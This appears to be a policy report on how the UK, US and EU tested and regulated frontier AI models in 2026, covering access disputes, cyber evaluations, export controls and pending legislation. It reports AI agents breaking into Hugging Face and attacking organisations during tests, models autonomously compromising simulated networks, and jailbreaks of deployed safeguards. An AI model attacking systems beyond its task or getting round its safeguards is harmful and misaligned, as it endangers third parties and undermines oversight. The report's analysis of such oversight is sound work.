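Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced on 12 October that AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models", including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said the government had worked with Washington and the developers to keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he credited talks at the UN and a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. Bloomberg's report in NDTV Profit called the outcome a reversal of American policy and cited The Telegraph's account of Narayan's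 lobbying for it.

Narayan named only one of the models AISI was testing. It was Google's, while the reports about the White House request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. A Reuters report in The Indian Express noted that ministers had also never confirmed that AISI had lost access beyond Mythos 5.1. His announcement therefore did not establish exactly what access Britain had lost or regained.

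Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country reliant on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but that he was "very confident" AISI would be able to test the latest models. The dispute showed that AISI's work could depend on the consent of the American government as well as the developers. Britain secured that consent within about three weeks of the reports, but only through diplomacy that it might have to repeat.

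Without early access, AISI could still have tested Claude Opus 5.5 after its launch, but Mythos 5.1 was not for sale to the public. Testers who wait for a public release usually get a version with all its safeguards on. They can learn how well the safeguards work, but they may not find out what the model could do if someone bypassed them.

### Whether a British statute would have changed the outcome

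Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but by December 2025 the government had not introduced a bill, as LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained. Suppose Parliament had passed a bill before the dispute that required developers to let AISI test any advanced model before offering it in Britain.

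Such a law would probably not have covered Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States could use the model, so the company was not offering it in Britain and would have had no duty to submit it. Parliament could have written a broader law covering every advanced model made by a company with British customers, and a regulator could have fined Anthropic through its London office. But demanding an unreleased model held on American computers would have been a much more aggressive use of British power, and Anthropic and the US government would probably have resisted.

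The law would have been more useful for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's new GPT-6 models, which the companies launched publicly. A developer that wanted British customers from the first day would have had to give AISI the model beforehand. A company can more easily refuse a request like the White House's if complying would break the law in a major market. The developer could also have explained to Washington that it had to share the model with AISI to launch in Britain.

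Washington had already used export restrictions to keep foreigners from using Anthropic's models, and it could have responded by turning its request into a legal order. American law would then have required Anthropic and OpenAI to delay their launches in Britain. British businesses would have waited longer for the new models, and AISI would still have had nothing to test.

A statute would therefore have helped most if the obstacle was a developer's own reluctance, and least if it was a firm decision by the American government. In September 2026 the obstacle was probably somewhere in between, because the White House reportedly asked the companies to wait but is not known to have ordered them to. British law could plausibly have overcome that obstacle for the public models. It could also plausibly have provoked a stricter American response, given President Trump's hostility to foreign regulation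 of American technology.

In April 2026 AISI had access to the original Mythos model without any statute, while the European Union had no access, even though its AI Act was already law. This shows that a developer may prefer to share a sensitive model with a body it trusts and whose staff can test it well, regardless of what the law requires. It was not a fair test of what legal powers can achieve, because the EU could not yet enforce its rules on such models.

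A more modest statute could have helped by requiring ministers to tell Parliament promptly when a developer refused access and what reason it gave, without forcing anyone to share a model. MPs learned about Mythos 5.1 from a newspaper, and de Zoete's letter came only afterwards. Ministers could start reporting refusals voluntarily, but a legal duty would stop them from keeping quiet about any that embarrassed them.

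### Testing after access returned

AISI's next major result suggests that it had real access to OpenAI's models, at least. On 1 December 2026 it published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI confirmed that the institute had tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The versions AISI tested lacked the cyber safeguards of the public ones, so OpenAI had given it access that ordinary customers could not buy.

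The institute had spent five months building the test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. In its earlier simulations, the designers had planted a route for an attacker to find. They planted none in Zero Energy, and the institute had reviewed the network's design for security weaknesses. The institute expected no model released in 2026 to break in.

| Published | Model | Simulation | Completed attempts |
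|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Newer Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Newer Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 uninterrupted |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Its median run took about 15 hours and cost $168, compared with a median cost of $429 for GPT-6 Astra. De Zoete said that AISI had expected the simulation "to hold for a lot longer".

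A configuration error made the test easier than AISI had intended by giving the models more access to internal systems at the start, although they still had no login details. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that breaking into a network from outside is different from starting within it. The simulation also left out the security staff who might notice a real attack and respond. The configuration error applied to both Astra models, so it doesn't explain why the newer one was cheaper and faster.

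The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, used the results to update its advice. It told organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to take old systems offline. It acknowledged that these measures were not new but said they had become more urgent. Five months of work on a test had produced a clear warning, but AISI now needed a harder test to tell the best models apart.

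AISI also briefed Burnham directly. He saw the cyber results before they became public, and on 30 November the institute published its directors' *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The letter warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though the directors said they were "highly uncertain" about this. Burnham quoted it to a parliamentary committee the same day, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. His government's response to the developers, set out in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, asked them to be transparent and offered AISI's help with independent evaluations. More than three years after Sunak's first announcement, AISI's access still depended on requests and offers.

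### Fixed flaws and unknown effects on releases

AISI's record is good evidence that a government body can, with developers' consent, test advanced models quickly and find flaws that developers then fix. It is much weaker evidence that such a body can delay or stop a release, since no developer is publicly known to have postponed or cancelled a model because of an AISI result.

The best-known cases of restraint in 2026 started inside the companies. Anthropic had already decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public when AISI published its evaluation. In August OpenAI said, based on its own preliminary tests, that it could not rule out a critical level of cyber capability in its forthcoming Astra model. According to Business Today's *Stop training new models*, Anthropic later told Axios that it might slow down or hold back releases even at a commercial cost, and presented this as its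 own policy.

AISI may still have influenced some of these decisions in private. Its testers share results with developers before publishing them, and a company that delays a launch doesn't have to disclose all its reasons. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, before OpenAI released it with tighter safeguards and required additional security checks for wider access, but OpenAI might have taken the same precautions without AISI's testing.

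Unlike the British drug committee of the 1960s, AISI has no tally of approvals and rejections by which to judge its influence. Developers could partly make up for this by publishing the release dates and safeguards they had planned before AISI's feedback, and what they changed afterwards.

Avoided harm is even harder to measure. Nobody can observe how many attacks were prevented by fixing a jailbreak, and attackers may have switched to another model. The cyberattack that took down some of the Department for Work and Pensions' online services in November 2026 is weak evidence about AISI's value, because nobody can know how many attacks there would have been without its warnings.

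## The United States: an institute without a statute and controls imposed without it

Most leading developers are American, but the American centre has no statute to protect its position. In 2026 the Trump administration removed the centre's new director, deleted a public description of its testing agreements and reportedly told it to stop publishing assessments of AI models. In June the administration forced two of Anthropic's models off the market, and the centre's testers seem to have had little influence on that decision.

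### CAISI since 2025

In its first year, the Trump administration kept using the institute but changed its purpose. The institute survived when President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, and the following month it began a research partnership with Scale AI, a company that makes data and tests for AI models. In June the administration renamed it CAISI and shifted its focus towards national security. In July the White House's AI Action Plan gave NIST further work, such as adding AI incidents to the government's standard advice on cyber incidents.

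CAISI's troubles began in April 2026, when the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. In May the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about CAISI's agreements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, Transformer reports. Burns's replacement resigned after a few months, and by November the head of NIST was also the centre's acting director, according to the Associated Press.

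Several outlets reported Burns's removal, and the change to the web page was publicly visible, but the reasons for both are less certain. Transformer says that people attributed the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, which the White House has not confirmed. The Commerce Department did not explain why the web page was missing, and deleting a description of an agreement does not end the agreement.

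Outsiders can see that the centre's reports stopped, and members of Congress asked why, but the claim that the administration ordered the halt comes from press reports, not a published instruction. The centre did not stop publishing entirely. In October it worked with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) on ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents escape their operators' controls (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). On 24 November it asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft about measuring how much AI models help their users.

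The partnership with Scale also produced a public test, DualChem, in late October. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve either harmless or dangerous purposes. Scale ran about 30 advanced models on it and found that they were typically right about half the time, while the best scored about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The models usually answered a question even when they recognised that it could have a dangerous use. CAISI used to publish findings of this kind itself, but these came from a private company.

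Accounts differ on what the centre's staff were doing in June. Dean Ball, the AI Action Plan's main author, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that they had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis and could not even communicate with other agencies. Two unnamed sources told Transformer that testing and research had continued as usual. Both accounts could be partly right if the order was temporary or covered only some of the work.

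Two unnamed former officials also told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political appointees could alter or suppress the findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Because the centre has no statute, the White House can make such a change without telling Congress, and a later president can reverse it in the same way.

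Companies' documents suggest that the centre's role has shrunk. In 2025 Anthropic credited British and American government testers with finding flaws in its safeguards. Transformer notes that the documents published with GPT-5.6, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in 2026 list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. Companies choose what to put in these documents, so CAISI may have found flaws that they left out.

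### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary system for the government to examine advanced models before their release. It gave the main responsibility for designing the tests to the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA). The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, was not among them, although the three had to consult other agencies.

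The agencies develop classified benchmarks that measure a model's ability to carry out or assist cyberattacks. A model that reaches a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with "trusted partners", organisations such as critical infrastructure companies that receive the model early. Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' briefings, describes the 30 days as coming before broader release. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) specifies that they come before release to the trusted partners, so the public could wait considerably longer than 30 days.

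The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit for developing or distributing a model, so in principle a developer could ignore the process and release its model.

The Federation of American Scientists, which campaigns for the use of science in policy, objects that the NSA's director both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it. If the NSA makes a mistake, no outside expert could catch it. The federation suggests bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already do classified work and do not depend on AI developers for money. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. It concedes that adding another assessor would take time and resources.

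The White House finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Keeping the test questions secret is sensible, because it stops developers from preparing a model for them, but the government could still publish who decides, how long the decision takes and how a company can challenge it.

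### How two Anthropic models left the market

The administration turned to compulsory measures about two weeks after the voluntary system began. Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, had reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a jailbreak in Fable 5, a model Anthropic had released to the public. Senior officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 voluntarily. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, arguing that a "narrow potential jailbreak" did not justify removing the models for everyone. The Commerce Department then imposed export controls on both models (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

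The controls applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic said it could not distinguish foreign users and employees in real time, so it withdrew both models from public use everywhere. The Commerce Department's use of a law meant for foreign customers therefore cut off American customers too. The department also seems to have treated using a model over the internet as an export, which the government had not traditionally done. Four House members from both parties wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to ask for the legal basis, and Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with developers in Canada, sued the government.

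Officials told *WIRED* that the White House's first condition for lifting the controls was a guarantee from Anthropic that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of its most advanced models. No developer could honestly have promised this, because AISI's red team has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested.

After two weeks of negotiation, the administration accepted less than it had sought. On 26 June it let about 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls completely. Anthropic said it had blocked the jailbreak that started the dispute and was working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a shared way to grade how serious a jailbreak is. Lutnick warned the company that his department "reserves the right to reevaluate" if it broke its commitments.

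Chris Fall, who led CAISI at the time, received a briefing on the model's capabilities and held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. His office also seems to have tested the model a few days before it went offline. But Transformer concludes that these evaluations had little influence on the result, which it attributes to a struggle among people close to the president. Politico named seven officials who took part in the early discussions, including Bessent, Lutnick and several White House aides, and none of them worked at CAISI.

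The central disagreement was technical. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow, meaning it worked on only some harmful requests. A targeted fix might have been enough for a narrow jailbreak, but if it was close to universal, there was a much stronger case for withdrawing the model until Anthropic had rebuilt its safeguards. CAISI's staff had the skills to test how widely the jailbreak worked. They may have done so, but without a published assessment, neither Congress nor Anthropic's customers could judge whether the controls were proportionate.

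### GPT-5.6 and the power of a request

In late June, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of American companies and organisations that the White House had vetted. OpenAI had planned a wider release but agreed. In a leaked memo, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was not the company's preferred approach and that he hoped to find a more sustainable one for future models. The administration later approved the release, and Transformer reports that CAISI was again only marginally involved.

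In this case the government made a request instead of imposing export controls. OpenAI had just seen what happened when Anthropic turned down a request, which probably made it harder to refuse. As with the British drug companies of the 1960s, voluntary cooperation depended partly on what the government might do otherwise. But the drug companies knew which committee would review their evidence and roughly what it wanted, while OpenAI had to satisfy officials who had not published their standards.

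### Licensing without published standards

Ball argued that the executive order had in practice created a licensing system. He complained mainly that nobody knew how to obtain a licence. He thought that even the administration did not know which safety measures would satisfy it, and that it would therefore keep refusing general releases until it had a standard. He also doubted that a standard written in June would still be relevant by September, because models were improving so quickly.

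He was especially worried about the cost of delay. A developer earns back much of the enormous cost of training a leading model in the few months before competitors catch up, so each lost week is expensive. Companies building new data centres are also counting on customers around the world and could not justify the investment if only 100 approved companies could use the best models.

Ball's safety argument is that developers learn how to make good safeguards by watching how large numbers of people use a model, which they cannot do if they never release it. He adds that limited access leaves the most powerful technology with the government and big companies, which already have the most power. These are reasonable points, but they apply best to problems a developer can fix afterwards. If a jailbreak helps somebody carry out a serious attack, the developer may learn from it too late.

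When Ball wrote this, he was about to join OpenAI, which stood to gain from faster approvals, though he said he was not speaking for the company. But people with different interests made similar criticisms. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who wants stricter rules for developers, complained of "No law. No process. No oversight." Brad Carson, whose group Americans for Responsible Innovation supports AI regulation, warned that improvised decisions could let dangerous technology through as well as damage American companies.

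The administration had a serious security case too. AISI had found in April that an earlier Mythos model could take over a small, weakly defended company network on its own. If a jailbreak gave everyone with an account access to similar abilities, officials could not wait for Congress to pass a law. Export controls let them act within days and reverse the decision once Anthropic had fixed the problem. Ball himself called the security concerns legitimate and blamed some officials and their allies for playing them down over the previous year.

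Later events partly contradicted Ball's prediction. The administration lifted the controls on Anthropic within weeks and approved GPT-5.6, so it did not always refuse. But it published no standard, so the next developer still could not tell what it would have to do. The administration's security case supports an emergency power to stop a release, but gives much less support to using that power without a written threshold, a public explanation or a clear role for the government's own testers.

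Anthropic did not oppose government control in principle. Earlier that month it had proposed compulsory testing by independent experts and a government power to block or reverse dangerous releases, through a transparent process based on technical facts. A few days later, the government blocked its models without such a process.

### Bills to give CAISI a statute

Members of both parties have tried to put the centre into law. In February 2026 two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, MeriTalk reported. The bill would establish CAISI in law, support voluntary standards and new testing methods, and make it easier for the government to hire AI experts. It would also require a review of federal rules that might hold back AI. A Senate committee approved an earlier version by voice vote in 2024, but it did not become law.

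The House bill that has advanced furthest is H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. It would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year for it from fiscal year 2027 to 2032. It would also commission a study of whether the centre should leave NIST and needs more powers. The House Science Committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June, during the dispute over Anthropic's models.

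Obernolte thought $20 million was insufficient. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that he proposed an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew exactly how much the centre needed. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a limit on how many "critical technical experts" it could hire. Transformer also attributes the low figure to a House rule that capped the authorisation at $20 million.

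The lower sum would be double CAISI's 2026 appropriation but less than both the administration's 2027 request and IFP's estimate for a minimal version of the centre. Open opposition does not explain the shortage. In July the White House's science director, Michael Kratsios, told Obernolte that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", partly because its experts could earn far more in private companies, according to FedScoop. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the $100 million amendment.

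Establishing the centre in statute would make it harder to abolish and might help it recruit, but would not by itself have prevented much of what happened in 2026. A statute can establish an office and still let the president dismiss its director, keep its reports private and ignore its advice. To change that, Congress would have to write specific protections, such as a duty to publish findings or a requirement that the Commerce Department obtain the centre's assessment before restricting a model.

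On 4 June, Obernolte and Trahan released a much larger discussion draft, the 269-page Great American AI Act. It would apply to companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and pay for independent audits twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, move it out of NIST and have it license the auditors. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

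The draft would also override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, which most Democrats opposed. As a single bill it might have needed approval from up to eight committees, so Obernolte and Trahan split it up. On 23 July they introduced its safety rules as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The committee unanimously supported codifying CAISI, but the dispute over state laws carried over to the FRONTIER Act.

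| Proposal | What it would do | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Codify CAISI and support voluntary standards | Introduced in the Senate on 26 February |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Codify CAISI with $20 million a year | Approved by committee, 29–0 |
| Great American AI Act | Require audits, fund CAISI at $100 million a year, override some state laws | Discussion draft, split into separate bills |
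| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Require safety plans, incident reports and audits | Introduced on 23 July, under revision |
| American AI Security Act | Require the NSA to review advanced models | Introduced on 10 November |

None of the bills that came out of the draft had reached the House floor by mid-September. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) quotes Obernolte calling the process "frustratingly slow" and reports that he hoped to combine the bills for a vote in December. In late November he still hoped to get the package through before the new Congress met, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). There were no reports of a floor vote by early December, and Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) noted on 2 December that the country still had no comprehensive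 federal AI law.

Bills that had not passed would expire when the Congress ended on 3 January 2027, and the midterm elections had changed the negotiations. After Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, Trahan began rewriting the FRONTIER Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains that her version would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal one does. It would also require developers to disclose more about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI.

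The new Democratic majorities make stricter rules more likely to pass Congress but not necessarily more likely to become law, because overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber and the Democrats are well short of that. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects bipartisan support in several areas but considers the timing and scope of any law uncertain. Sponsors of a bill to codify the centre would probably have to start again in the new Congress, even though no member of the House committee voted against the last one.

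### Why a mandatory test depends on the tester

Congress could go further than codification and make testing compulsory. OpenAI proposed a version of this on 2 June in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, its blueprint for a federal law. Once CAISI had enough expertise, developers would have to let it evaluate their most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline, even for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

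Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a review for the Institute for Security and Technology named after the blueprint, argues that this deadline could make a compulsory test nearly optional. The requirement would apply in full only if CAISI could keep up with every important release. It would be weakest when testers had the most work, such as when several companies had new models ready at once.

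A rough calculation shows how CAISI's budget limits the number of models it can test at once. The calculation assumes, for illustration, that a thorough evaluation occupies ten technical staff for the whole period allowed. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 per employee, CAISI's $10 million would pay for 28 people, or two teams, if it spent nothing on anything else. The $20 million in H.R. 9363 would pay for five teams, and $100 million for 28. Anthropic and OpenAI launched three models between them on 22 September 2026, and with two teams CAISI would have had to leave one untested.

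More money would not solve all of CAISI's problems. Khan points out that there is no accepted way to measure recursive self-improvement or the risk of losing control of an AI system, although the blueprint would have developers evaluate both. Even CAISI's guidance on measuring how much a model helps its users, a more established kind of test, was still a draft in November. CAISI would also need secure computers for classified work and experts who could earn more elsewhere. OpenAI's plan would have CAISI develop some of the methods with the companies whose models it tests, which Khan thinks could let those companies influence what counts as dangerous.

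Khan also warns Congress not to override state laws before the federal system is ready, because the state rules would disappear at once and the federal ones might take years to work. For example, four years after a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, the government still had not settled which incidents companies must report. Building up the centre before giving it compulsory duties would therefore shorten the delay between passing a law and being able to apply it.

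OpenAI's blueprint does say that compulsory testing should begin only once CAISI is ready. But a centre with enough staff when the law takes effect could lose its director or its budget a year later, and the deadline would still let untested models through. Khan grants that the plan has the legitimate aim of not making one government office the censor of every new model. She would prefer to match the centre's funding to the number of models it has to test, or to allow a limited extension when it runs late.

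The American AI Security Act, which two House members from opposite parties introduced in November, includes such an extension. It would give the NSA 30 days to review a model and possibly another 30, and developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before release. The bill is stronger than OpenAI's proposal but has a similar weakness. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* (2026) notes that a developer could still release its model if the government did not finish the review in time.

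Congress could reverse the rule, so that no model could go on sale until the government had finished testing it. Developers would then have no reason to hope for a slow review. But a president could keep a company's model off the market by understaffing the testers, and the administration's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 makes that a realistic concern.

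## Countries compared by whether law or testing capacity came first

The bills before Congress would give new duties to a centre that may be too small to perform them. The European Union took the same risk when it wrote AI developers' duties into law while still hiring the people who would enforce them. Japan and South Korea opened institutes first and passed AI laws soon afterwards. Several other countries have an institute but no AI law, while California, New York and Illinois have passed AI laws without setting up an institute.

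| Jurisdiction | Testing body founded | AI statute | Powers to compel developers | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | January 2024 | June 2024 | August 2026 | About 40 in the safety unit, most of them technical |
| Japan | February 2024 | May 2025 | None | – |
| South Korea | November 2024 | December 2024 | January 2026 | – |
| United Kingdom | November 2023 | None | None | More than 100 |
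| United States (federal) | November 2023 | None | None | About a dozen staff in all in October 2024 |
| Singapore, Canada, India, Australia | 2024 to 2026 | None | None | – |
| California | None | September 2025 | January 2026 | No testing body |
| New York | None | December 2025 | January 2027 | No testing body |

### The European Union's law and its late enforcers

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021 without specific rules for general-purpose models such as those that later powered ChatGPT. Negotiators agreed on such rules in December 2023 and put the Commission in charge of enforcing them through a new AI Office.

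The Commission set up the office by its own decision on 24 January 2024, six months before the act entered into force, according to the encyclopedia entry *European Artificial Intelligence Office*. AISI was also created by executive decision, but its founders did not know whether Parliament would pass any duties for it to enforce, while the Commission already knew roughly what its office would have to enforce.

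The duties arrived in stages, and EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the main dates. From 2 August 2025, companies releasing a new general-purpose model had to follow rules on transparency and copyright. If they had used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it, they also had to notify the Commission and keep the model safe and secure. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into line. The Commission could not investigate or fine anyone until 2 August 2026, a year after the first duties took effect.

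The office needed that year because it was short of staff. In May 2024 the Commission announced that the office would have more than 140 staff when it began work that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). In autumn 2025, when the duties were already in force, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put the number at just over 125.

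By July 2026 the European Commission's AI Office had 145 staff, but only 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told a member of the European Parliament that most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

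The most important technical posts took the longest to fill. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in December that the safety unit was getting its first permanent head, Matthieu Delescluse, after a vacancy of about a year and a half. Delescluse has a doctorate in neuroscience and a long career in telecoms policy but no direct experience of AI safety, according to *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, from the Croatian news site tportal. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024. The Commission announced its choice, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, about 20 months later, around the time its enforcement powers began. It appointed a panel of 60 outside experts only two months before those powers began, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

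Transformer blames low pay, slow hiring and nationality rules at the AI Office. Advertised salaries ranged from about $55,000 to $120,000, far below what leading AI companies pay, and some candidates took other jobs while they waited for an answer. Staff must be EU citizens, and the office faces political pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. AISI had more flexible pay and could hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. At least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025.

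None of these obstacles came from passing the law first. The Commission would have had the same pay scales and nationality rules if it had opened a research institute instead. The hiring record therefore reflects the Commission's practices as an employer more than the decision to legislate first, except that the act's fixed dates made the delays more serious.

An opinion article in European Business Review complained that one country, evidently Britain, had five times the EU's capacity for AI oversight despite having no law to implement. The gap has since narrowed. Britain's AISI now has about 100 technical staff, roughly two and a half times as many people as the EU's safety unit. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts for 2027 if the budget allows. Pour Demain, a think tank, wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

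### How the code of practice supplied the technical detail

The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, reduce systemic (large-scale) risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. It does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much. The EU left those questions to a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners. The Commission published it in July 2025, two months after the act's deadline and about three weeks before the duties took effect.

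The code's safety chapter covers four main risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation. Developers that sign must write a safety framework, test for these risks, and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. The code also fills smaller gaps. For instance, the act has no separate rules for AI agents, so the European Commission, in an official answer, refers developers to the code's measures on model autonomy and tool use.

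Companies may comply with the EU AI Act without signing the code of practice for general-purpose AI, but Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes that those that do not sign can expect more questions from the Commission. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

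The line between the law and the code can confuse even the people in charge. The act does not require developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, as *Toward a Federal Framework* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, points out. That requirement is in the code, which has some exceptions and applies only to companies that chose to sign it. But Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the act requires outside testing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), a Portuguese report.

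Some documentary evidence suggests that safety institutes influenced the code. Nitarshan Rajkumar and Alexander Zacherl, two vice-chairs of the groups that drafted its safety rules, had earlier been involved with the British institute. Rajkumar helped to found it as a government adviser, and Zacherl worked there. The AI Office and the American institute also opened a technical dialogue in July 2024, which Araujo and colleagues list among the office's partnerships. Friederike Grosse-Holz moved from the British institute to the AI Office's safety unit, but this does not show that she worked on the code.

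The code's examples of evaluations also include methods that AISI planned or ran in its first months, namely question sets, red-teaming and human uplift studies. But developers and private testers such as METR used similar methods, so they could have come from elsewhere. The evidence supports the claim that people with institute experience helped to write the code, but it does not establish that AISI's methods became European rules.

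Another part of the act was delayed, even though the law came first, because companies and regulators had to wait for technical standards. The EU had planned to start applying its rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, in August 2026, but the standards explaining how to comply were not ready. The EU postponed the rules to December 2027 for standalone systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

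### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office now has three powers over developers of general-purpose models, and Christoph explains how they build on each other. It can demand documents and information. If these are not enough, or if the expert panel warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to evaluate it. The developer must give the evaluators access. If the Office finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the developer to fix the problem or, at the extreme, withdraw the model from the European market. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

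These powers go far beyond anything AISI has, but they do not create a European equivalent of its pre-deployment testing. The AI Office needs a reason to evaluate a particular model, and developers do not have to submit every new model for a government test before release. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical compliance dialogues, in which staff informally discuss risks with a developer, as the "first tool of choice", with the formal powers in reserve.

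The AI Office first used its powers on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, which must be wrong, since Borak (2026) covered the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The office sent the requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Some questions concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data.

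The Commission already had a harder case to deal with. In July OpenAI had disclosed that, during its tests, agents running on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic had then disclosed that its models had attacked three organisations during tests. In October the Commission contacted both companies about the incidents, and on 6 November it sent more questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, which ones had affected Europe, and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

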